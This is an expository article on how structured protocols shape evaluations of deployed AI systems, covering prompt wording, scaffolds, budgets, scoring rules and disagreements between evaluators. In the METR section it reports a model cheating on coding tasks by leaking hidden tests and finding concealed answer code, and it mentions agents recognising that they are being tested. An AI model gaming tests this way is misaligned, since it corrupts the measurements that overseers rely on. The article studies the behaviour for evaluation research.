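# Structured elicitation protocols for evaluating what deployed AI systems can and cannot do

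## What is being elicited, and what makes a protocol structured?

An AI evaluation is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how well, and where it stops working. The evaluator must choose the questions, their wording, the tools the system may use, the number of attempts and when to stop. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what the system can do, through prompts, tools, settings, surrounding software or further training. A structured protocol is a set of written rules, fixed before testing starts, on what to test, how to elicit, when to stop, how to score and what to record. In unstructured elicitation, the evaluator makes these decisions during testing.

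A fictional example helps distinguish the terms. A wholesale company uses an AI assistant in its accounts office. The assistant reads supplier invoices, which arrive as clean PDFs or crooked scans, and answers staff questions about when a bill is due, whether it has been paid, and how much the company owes a supplier in total. The company wants to know which of these jobs it can leave to the assistant, so it asks two evaluators, A and B, to examine it separately, with the same access and the same amount of time.

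### Capabilities, limits and the system under test

The field's vocabulary is still unsettled. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and asked the public to comment on the definitions of "testing" and "evaluation".

"Capability" is even harder to define. *Just aware enough* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating artificial systems, adopts a definition from Harding and Sharadin (2024), on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". The last condition matters because failures caused by refusing or misreading a request are weak evidence of what a model can do. The definition reflects an older distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, its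 use of that knowledge on one occasion. A competent system may still fail, for example because it was given a garbled scan, and a system without the competence may succeed by luck.

Other definitions emphasize stability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when the average score over many questions and many prompt wordings stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of phrasing. For the invoice assistant, the baseline might be the score of a clerk who answers "thirty days after the invoice date" to every question about payment, which would often be right. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This boundary depends on the evaluator's budget, since some evaluators count extra training as elicitation.

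One wrong answer proves little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, because the cause may be an unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the code that reads the answer. A weakness worth reporting shows up across a group of similar cases. The same reasoning applies to a functional limit, which is a kind of task, or a level of difficulty, at which the system stops performing reliably under stated conditions. For example, an assistant has a functional limit if, with the company's own settings, it misses the due date on most scans with handwritten corrections, but a wrong answer on invoice 14 alone would not establish one.

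The stated conditions also determine what the evaluator is testing. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, provider and settings as users encounter it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) divides this into identity conditions (name, version, whether someone has fine-tuned the model) and operational context (access route, configuration, tools, token or query budget). The provider also matters because the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. If the invoice assistant's scanning software drops the last line of every page, the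 deployed system has that limit however good the model is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits how the evaluator elicited it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A system's capabilities, or what it can do, also differ from its propensities, or what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes them by their effect on performance. More of a capability always helps, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can hurt. For example, an assistant that processes invoices could cause harm if it never admitted that it couldn't read a total, but it would be of little use if it said so on every second invoice.

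Expert elicitation is a different activity, despite the similar name, and means asking people for judgements or probabilities. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from software engineering. Seven experienced testers at Ericsson rated five styles of testing against 17 criteria, such as ease of reproducing a defect, and then divided 100 imaginary dollars among the criteria to show which mattered most. Each style's score was the sum of its ratings weighted by these priorities, and its share of the total score became its recommended share of testing time. The exercise collected the testers' opinions and involved no software testing. An evaluation can use both kinds of elicitation. For example, an evaluator might ask accounts staff which invoices cause them trouble (expert elicitation)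 and then run those invoices through the AI assistant (elicitation from the AI system).

### Typical use or the upper bound

An evaluation can target typical performance, which is what users ordinarily get, or the upper bound, which is what the system could do if someone put real effort into eliciting it. The International Network notes that capability elicitation "does not always mean" aiming for the upper bound; the effort should fit what the evaluator wants to measure.

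If the company only wants to know how often staff will get a wrong payment date, A should copy the conditions of the office: hurried questions, safeguards on, one attempt, and the company's own instructions. Any help that staff will not have would inflate the score. The test prompts still need care, because a format that no member of staff would use can make the score too low.

Now suppose the company worries that a dishonest employee could coax the assistant into revealing suppliers' bank details. It would learn almost nothing from the hurried question, and B should try what a determined employee would try. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, a scaffold (software that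 gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act), and several copies of the model criticising one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator observed and the performance that better elicitation would have reached.

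The two aims can produce very different numbers from the same behaviour. Suppose the assistant reconciles a year of one supplier's bills correctly on 20% of attempts, which is the success rate for staff who ask once. An evaluator who allows ten independent attempts and counts a success if any of them works will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will probably misjudge the assistant.

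In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that finding the frontier of capability calls for a few expensive attempts in which people may remove incidental obstacles. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable manual intervention, at a total cost of about $1,000. This was a single run, and they concede that a one-off success may show feasibility "yet say little about what one would expect" on a typical attempt.

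The aim also determines how much two evaluations must have in common. The International Network advises keeping the scoring constant in every comparison, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may severely impair another. This advice is practitioners' judgement, though it follows fairly directly from the two aims.

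### Choosing what a score means

Even if A and B settle all this and both find that the assistant answers 80% of their questions correctly, they may still disagree about what they have learned. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every score rests on a theory of what it means to be capable, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Jo and Wilson borrow five such theories from the testing of people.

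Classical test theory, the simplest measurement model, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε. Capability is then estimated as the average score over the questions, with every question counting equally. Most AI benchmarks are scored this way, with the model left unstated. Item response theory gives the system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a loading a, which sets how strongly ability affects the chance of success. The probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Under this theory, 80% on hard invoices shows more ability than 80% on easy ones.

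Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single number with a list of skills the system has or lacks. For example, working out a discounted total requires reading a table, finding the discount terms and subtracting. The strict version treats all three skills as necessary, but includes a small "slip" probability that a system with every skill answers wrong and a "guess" probability that a system missing at least one answers right. Bayesian network models also let some skills depend on others. Response time models also use how long an answer takes. For AI systems, computation used is a better measure than time, since network delays have nothing to do with ability.

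Jo and Wilson then applied the first four theories to the same data from seven open-source language models on eight tasks, with each question in several phrasings. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but one model that scored equally well on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with the easier questions. The skill-based theories disagreed about social reasoning. The diagnostic model could explain poor results on film recommendations only by lowering its estimate of that skill, while the Bayesian network could attribute them to missing world knowledge, and so rated social reasoning markedly higher. The experiment was small, and the researchers defined the map of skills themselves. It shows that the choice of theory can change a diagnosis, but not which diagnosis was right.

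More important for protocols, Jo and Wilson also point out that AI systems shift systematically with wording, settings and context, whereas theories made for people treat errors as noise that cancels out over many questions. They write the score as φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε, where x is the phrasing, h the settings and c the surrounding context. If A and B phrase their questions differently, their scores may include different values of s(x), and asking more questions in the same style will not make their scores converge. A protocol that dictates the phrasing gives both of them the same s(x), so their results will agree better, but both will still include the shift.

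Jo and Wilson's remedy is an Evaluation Card, on which the evaluator states what a higher score means, whether the tasks share a structure of underlying skills, which sources of variation the evaluation holds fixed or averages over, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. They accept using a benchmark average to compare versions quickly, but argue that the average still depends on assumptions, which do harm once somebody quotes the number for another purpose. The company with the invoice assistant wants to know which jobs to hand over, so a list of skills or task types is more useful to it than a score of 80%.

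### From free exploration to a script

A protocol can be more or less structured. Software testers have long worked with different degrees of structure, and the five styles that the Ericsson testers rated form a scale based on what the tester receives before starting. The right-hand column applies this scale to the invented assistant.

| Degree of exploration | What the tester receives | Instruction to evaluator A |
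|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the thing to test | "Here is the assistant." |
| High | One or more broad goals as well | "Find out whether staff can rely on its payment dates." |
| Medium | Goals plus restrictions, such as risks, tools or functions to cover | "Do that, and concentrate on scans and foreign suppliers." |
| Low | Certain steps to follow; the tester picks the data | "Upload an invoice, ask for the due date, then ask again in other words." |
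| Fully scripted | Both the steps and the data | "Upload invoice 14 and type: When do we have to pay this?" |

The middle rows are what people usually mean by semi-structured testing. Ghazi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which testers have less freedom to explore as their brief contains more. The Ericsson group, whose work was mostly scripted, recommended more exploration after the exercise. However, its seven practitioners were judging conventional software, not AI systems, and the researchers acknowledge that a group used to exploring might have rated things differently.

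One programme can cover most of the scale from open to scripted testing. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) examined applications for television, meal and travel advice. Field testers first had a "free play" session on any topic they liked, then pursued a set goal in their own words. Red teamers (people who try to make a system break its rules) had a target but chose their own attacks. NIST also tested the applications with a short list of ready-made prompts. The published example scores, based on annotators' labels, run from 0 to 10, with higher meaning riskier. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the ready-made prompts, 3.74 under red teaming and 3.56 in field testing. The travel application scored 0.72, 3.52 and 3.06. The ready-made prompts therefore made the meal planner look riskier than human testers did, and the travel application much safer. However, the pilot used only five to eight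 of these prompts for each of the two applications, and NIST did not design it to compare methods.

Protocol writers build structure out of four instruments, often in combination:

- A procedural checklist covers the evaluator's own conduct, as a list of steps to carry out, confirm or mark as not applicable. AISI's includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, guarding against data leakage and working through the prompting techniques that might help.
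- A test grid covers the ground. Its rows might be kinds of document and its columns kinds of question, so that an empty cell is visible. Each cell holds a group of similar cases, which is the level at which a functional limit shows up.
- A questionnaire collects answers in a fixed form from the people who did the testing. In ARIA, red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.
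- A rubric fixes the scoring, with discrete levels and explicit criteria that an output must meet to reach each one.

None of these has to fix every step of the evaluation. An evaluator can explore freely and score with a strict rubric, or follow a full grid and judge the answers intuitively. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts as evolving norms, so even a checklist written for rigour leaves room for improvisation.

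### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

Agreement among evaluators bears on a protocol's reliability but does not show that the protocol is valid. Reliability is how far repeated evaluations, or different evaluators, give the same result. (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean how consistently an AI agent itself behaves.) Validity is how far the result reflects the capability the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators often split it into construct validity, whether the test measures the intended concept, and external validity, whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

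A and B work carefully through the same list of 20 kinds of invoice, and their findings match on all 20. Neither tests a credit note, the document a supplier sends to cancel part of a bill, because credit notes are not on the list. The assistant treats credit notes as ordinary invoices and adds them to what the company owes. Reliability between A and B is perfect, but both have missed this limit. Without the list, A might have tested a credit note while B didn't. Their reports would then have disagreed, but the company would have learned of the error.

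*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives this worry a mathematical form. It starts from the familiar point that testing gives only a lower bound on capability, since a system may fail only because the evaluator asked badly. It adds that evaluators can certify only the distinctions they can draw themselves. An evaluator who doesn't know that credit notes differ from invoices will treat them as the same, and will count a correct answer on one as a correct answer on the other. The proof concerns an idealised evaluator, and the paper has no data on how often real evaluators share a blind spot.

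Calibration is the match between how sure an evaluator claims to be and how often the claims prove right. If A attaches 90% confidence to each of ten statements about the assistant and nine hold up, A is well calibrated on that small sample; if only six do, A is overconfident. Calibration can vary independently of the other two qualities. If A and B had written "95% sure that it handles every document our suppliers send", their matching results might well have seemed to justify the high number, although B had tested nothing that A had not. An evaluator with the same 20 results who wrote "reliable on these 20 kinds, untested on others" would also have missed the credit notes, but would have claimed nothing false.

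## Why do two evaluations of the same system disagree?

Suppose evaluator A reports that the invoice assistant gives the right payment date for 85% of invoices, and evaluator B reports 60%. A may have typed complete questions while B copied the hurried ones that staff send. A may also have accepted "mid-March" as a right answer. B may have tested a week later, after an unannounced change to the model, or may have scored lower by chance because the system's answers vary between runs. Agreeing on wording and scoring beforehand would have removed the first two causes. It would not have prevented the provider from changing the model, but dated records would have shown that A and B tested in different weeks.

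### A score depends on the way of asking

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, set out this dependence as a formula. Take a question x with a reference answer y, and let π stand for the interaction protocol, meaning the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), the formatting rules and the style requirements. Any way of asking counts as an interaction protocol, whether or not anyone has written it down. The model m produces a response r, and may produce a different one next time, so pₘ gives the probability of each response. A scoring rule h compares the response with the reference answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. The expected score on that question is

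cₘ(x, y; π) = E[h(r, y)], with r drawn from pₘ(· | x, π)

where E is the average over all the responses the model might give. Without a π, the formula yields no number. To describe a model in ordinary use, Song and colleagues average a second time, over the questions that users bring and the interaction protocols that they might reasonably use:

Cap(m) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_π [cₘ(x, y; π)]

Suppose an invoice assistant answers 60% of hurried questions and 90% of complete ones correctly, and three quarters of the questions from staff are hurried. Its accuracy in use is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 67.5%. An evaluator who tests only one style of question will report 60% or 90%, and neither matches the accuracy the company gets. The 67.5% figure also depends on an estimate of how often staff ask hurried questions.

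Song and colleagues have prompts and formats in mind, but π can also cover scaffolds, tools and budgets, since these condition the response too. The evaluator chooses π, the scoring rule h and the number of responses to collect, while the system and its provider determine pₘ. A structured protocol can therefore remove disagreement that comes from the evaluator's choices, but it can only record changes in pₘ.

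| Source of variation | Where it enters the formula | Can written rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and answer format | π | Yes |
| Scaffold and tools | π | Yes |
| Token budget and reasoning effort | π | Yes |
| Number of attempts | How many r the evaluator collects | The choice of number, yes; the system's own randomness, no |
| Scoring decisions | h | Mostly |
| Safeguards | π if the evaluator can switch them off, otherwise pₘ | Only with the right access |
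| Provider and serving configuration | pₘ | The choice of provider, yes; what the provider does, no |
| Silent updates | pₘ | No |

### Wording and answer format

To measure the effect of wording, Song and colleagues tested a range of models on fixed sets of questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks under different system prompts. The prompts were ones a product team might write, such as instructions to give only the letter of the answer, to be concise, or to be cautious and verify. The standard deviation of a model's overall accuracy across prompts ranged from 0.63 percentage points for the most consistent model to 2.63 for the least consistent.

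Even spreads this small can reorder models with close scores on a leaderboard. If two evaluators each pick one such prompt at random to test the model whose scores vary most, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points (√2 × 2.63). This evidence is experimental, but the design takes only one response for each combination of model, prompt and question, so some of the measured spread may come from randomness in the model's responses.

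The format of the answer can have a much larger effect. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, used a chess variant in which a player may secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite during play for the probability that each opposing piece was the royal one. When the model could name a few candidates and put the remaining probability under "other", 90.4% of its answers in the early part of the game were usable. When it had to list every opposing piece still on the board, only 24.6% were usable. Nearly all the rest included a piece that was no longer on the board or left out one that was.

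Joshi then supplied the list of pieces, so the model only had to fill in the probabilities, but its answers changed with the order of the list. On the three positions informative enough to test, reordering the list moved the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the same question did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only three positions and one model. Still, an evaluator who had used only one order would not have seen that the answers depended on it.

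### The ARC Prize case

Scaffolds determine what a model can see and remember from step to step. The best-documented example of this effect is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished far longer commercial games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes the low score largely to the scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the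 oldest messages. OpenAI rebuilt it to keep the model's reasoning and to summarize older material instead of dropping it, a step known as compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes). OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and it published results only for the two changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

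In September 2026 the foundation itself tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds, or "harnesses". As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are the scores on the games that the foundation keeps out of public view:

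| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in their columns, but they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to more than 80 at the low setting. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

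Here, the effect of reasoning effort depends on the scaffold. Changing the effort setting moves Astra's score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about three on the Provider Adapter. Two evaluators measuring how much reasoning effort matters to Astra could therefore reach opposite conclusions, both correct for their own scaffold. On the Standard harness, the score doesn't change steadily with effort, since no reasoning scores higher than a little. ARC Prize gives one score for each combination of scaffold and effort, without an interval, so the odd result at the low setting may be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the scaffolds.

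ARC Prize treats the two results as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation now publishes both results, with labels. It also tested Astra in a third scaffold that let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people who supplied the human baseline had no such tools.

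People often repeat a score without saying which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examined a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and the news site admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The widely repeated comparison credited Astra with a further 37 points that came with the change of harness.

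### Budgets and repeated attempts

Settings do not always matter this much. In 2025 the International Network held its third joint exercise, on AI agents, meaning models that plan and use tools over many steps. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) announced the exercise that July, so the results describe models from that period. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

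For the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The teams agreed on baseline settings, with ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then changed particular settings while holding the rest constant, and a statistical model estimated the effect of each change.

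Most of the changes made little difference. Extra instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect, nor did removing one of the agent's tools. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. Seah and colleagues call the result somewhat unexpected.

The finding is hard to generalize to other systems. The tools overlapped, so an agent without its command-line tool could often do the same job in Python. Both models failed so often on Cybench that changing a setting could hardly lower their scores. Temperature barely affected Model F, unlike the other model, but this may be because Model F also ran with tighter limits on unlikely words. The teams split the settings among themselves, so any difference between their set-ups would have been mixed with the effect of the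 settings, which is presumably why they ran common baselines first.

An agent can run out of tokens without being held back by the limit. On Cybench, doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed Model E's success rate, even though it had run out in about 81% of its failed attempts. It was using tokens without making progress, whereas Model F tended to stop long before the limit. The teams also estimated results for smaller budgets by counting a run as a success only if it had finished within the smaller budget. By that estimate, both models achieved nearly all their successes within the first 1 million tokens. The method assumes that an agent would work the same way on a smaller budget, which may not hold for one that can see how many tokens it has left.

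The same system can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On Intercode, Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 puzzles (57%), and Model E on 39 (49%). If an evaluation allows only one attempt per puzzle, an identical rerun might therefore change the result on any of about half the puzzles. More attempts make the average more stable, and in this exercise most of the improvement came from the first five.

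An evaluation protocol can fix the number of attempts, but the system will still be inconsistent when people use it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that variance is a liability in safety-critical engineering, because an acceptable average doesn't help if nobody can predict the individual outcome. An invoice assistant that gets each supplier's total right on five attempts out of ten averages 50%, and so does one that is always right for half the suppliers and always wrong for the rest. The company could work with the second assistant because its errors are predictable, but a protocol that records only the average would not distinguish the two.

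### The METR case

Evaluators who have the transcripts can still disagree about what they show. The research organisation METR (2026) faced an extreme case of this in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

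Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it dug out concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to choose what to do with those attempts, and it calculated the result all three ways:

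| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Only the scoring rule h differs between rows, yet the estimate moves by a factor of more than twenty with the same model, tasks and recorded attempts. The horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to one half, and few tasks are long enough to locate that point for a strong model. Scoring those few tasks differently therefore moves the estimate a long way. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours.

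Each rule also has a bias. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, when it may just have found a shorter way. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem when it only found the answer key. Discarding the attempts makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because most of the discarded attempts would otherwise have been failures.

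METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR had a standard scoring rule, and a protocol could have settled the rule beforehand, but agreeing on 11.3 hours would not have made that figure correct.

METR attributes the amount of cheating partly to the model's own tendencies and partly to the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Its test did not vary the wording, so it is unknown how much of Sol's cheating would have recurred in another laboratory's evaluation.

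Less dramatic scoring differences are probably more common. In the part of the network's exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, people and language models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language of the test, one model judge disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human annotators failed them for partial compliance, while some model judges passed them because the harm had not yet happened. Seah and colleagues noticed that human annotators also treated unclear cases differently. Some forced a pass or a fail, and others marked the case "not applicable", which removed it from the comparison between people and model judges.

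### Safeguards

An evaluator who scores refusals as wrong answers will make a capable system look incapable, and an evaluator can also mistake incapability for safety. In the network's exercise, agents often failed for technical reasons, with execution failures on about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Seah and colleagues warn that these failures made it hard to know whether the agents would still behave safely once they became more competent.

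Evidence on the size of the effect is scarcer. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards, but METR published no comparison of the two. Running both versions on the same tasks with the same scoring would isolate the effect. Evaluators without access to both versions can only note that the safeguards were on.

### Providers, degraded serving and silent updates

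Most evaluators use a model through a provider's online service. The name they enter, such as "gemini-3.1-flash-lite", identifies that service, and the provider can change what runs behind it. It might move the model to other hardware, run a compressed copy to save money, shorten the amount of text the model can take in, or alter a default setting. Outside evaluators usually can't see these changes. If performance drops as a result, they will find a functional limit that didn't exist a week earlier and may soon disappear.

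The evidence for such effects is mostly indirect. The International Network's warning about providers is based on practitioners' judgement. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which hardware, random seeds, prompt formatting and text-generation settings could all change which model ranked first in mathematical reasoning. That study concerns differences between set-ups. It is harder to detect when a system changes over time but keeps the same name, because the evaluator's own equipment tends to change over the same period.

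Joshi's chess experiment is a careful attempt to separate the two. In earlier work Joshi had found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse at guessing the hidden royal piece than a method that gave every piece the same probability. The measure is the model's error minus that method's error, so a positive number means the model did worse. Joshi asked three separate questions about the finding:

- Does it recur on new games with the original test code and settings? It did, with a deficit of 0.0530.
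- Does it change if somebody rebuilds the test but keeps the same model name on the same day? It did. The deficit was 0.0429 smaller with the rebuilt test, with a 95% interval from 0.0182 to 0.0667.
- Does it hold for the next model that Google offered? It did not. With the rebuilt test, Gemini 3.1 still showed a deficit, and Gemini 3.7 did better than the uniform guess.

Joshi's same-day comparison shows that rebuilding a test can make the measured deficit much smaller without any change by the provider. Someone who had rebuilt the test a few months later and seen the same drop might well have concluded that Google had quietly improved the model. The comparison doesn't show which part of the test caused the shift, because six components changed at once. Similarly, the comparison between the two Gemini models can't separate the effect of release from that of product tier, because the models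 differ in both.

Joshi also estimated the effect of the period in which the provider served the model, and got −0.0166, with an interval from −0.0483 to +0.0157. The interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear drift, but it also includes a change nearly as large as the original deficit, so the experiment doesn't rule drift out. To detect a silent update with any confidence, evaluators would need to run an unchanged test repeatedly over time, with many more games than Joshi had.

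Developers also change models openly, through further training. METR (2024) made a rough attempt to measure the effect, using agents built on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR recommends a safety margin in its evaluation guidance, because the system people use later may be more capable than the one an evaluator tested.

### When two institutes test the same agents

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to A and B's, a joint project of the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes tested whether agents doing office work, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds, would expose private information. They agreed on 12 scenarios, six written by each institute, and on the criteria for judging whether an agent had done the job correctly and handled the data safely.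 They used the same three models as agents and one further model as both simulated user and judge. Each institute then built its own test system and ran every scenario ten times with each agent model.

The systems differed in ways that two competent teams would consider minor. Singapore limited runs to 60 steps, and Korea limited them to 150 messages. In Singapore's version the simulated user talked with the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Some of Korea's office tools were live services, while Singapore used imitations or local copies. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion, for correctness and for safety.

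| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points, which is closer than one might expect from ARC-AGI-3. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that gap is at most about nine points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though singling out the largest of six gaps slightly overstates the evidence. Nearly all of the gap comes from correctness. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but it completed the whole task correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and only 21 of Korea's.

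The two institutes agreed on this strict measure but disagreed on others. In Singapore's runs, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria on both sets of scenarios. In Korea's runs of the Korean scenarios, Model A met the largest share, with 90.2% against 84.5%. A company choosing an agent for accuracy could have received different advice from the two institutes.

Part of the difference comes from how unfinished runs were counted. On the Korean scenarios, Model C completed the job correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. But Singapore had cut off eight of its 60 runs at the step limit and left them out of the calculation, while Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted those eight as failures, its figure would have been 56.7%, and the gap would have shrunk from 15 points to under 7. A written rule on unfinished runs could have removed more than half of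 this gap.

The rest of the disagreement is harder to explain. Baek and colleagues deliberately left the two systems different to see the same problem under independent conditions, so the project shows how far apart two careful teams can end up, but not which difference was responsible. Both institutes reached the models through hosted services, so a change by a provider between the two institutes' runs could also have contributed.

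The transcripts suggest some possible reasons for the disagreement. The simulated user sometimes invented facts. In one flight-booking run it confirmed a reservation that did not exist, and the agent continued as if the booking were real. In about 5% of Singapore's runs the simulated user began acting as the assistant, although this did not seem to affect the scores. Agents also sometimes noticed that they were being tested. One met an error at the payment stage, decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. The score reflects both how realistic the evaluators made the website and how the agent reacted to it, without separating the two.

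### Conditions that papers leave out

Baek and colleagues could examine the disagreement because both institutes recorded what they had done. Most published evaluations report much less. The *Frontier Lag* audit searched 112,303 records of papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts it examined give the date of the evaluation. Without the date, a reader can't know which version of a hosted model the researchers tested. Among papers about models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts report whether it was on. Astra's scores on the Standard harness differed by 27 points between no reasoning and maximum reasoning.

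Papers tend to draw conclusions broader than their tests. *Frontier Lag* estimates, after a statistical correction for misclassified abstracts, that 52.5% of abstracts state their findings about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time on an index of general capability. On that index, about one point separates close rivals, and 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point gap depends partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points, so the existence of a gap looks more certain than its size.

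These patterns concern how researchers report their work. The audit reran no evaluations, so it doesn't show how many results would have changed with other settings. To illustrate how omissions might add up, it starts from a strong published score on a programming benchmark and multiplies together the fraction of performance that remains as an evaluator removes reasoning, uses a cheaper model, drops the scaffold, takes away the tools and so on. The result is about 12% of the original capability.

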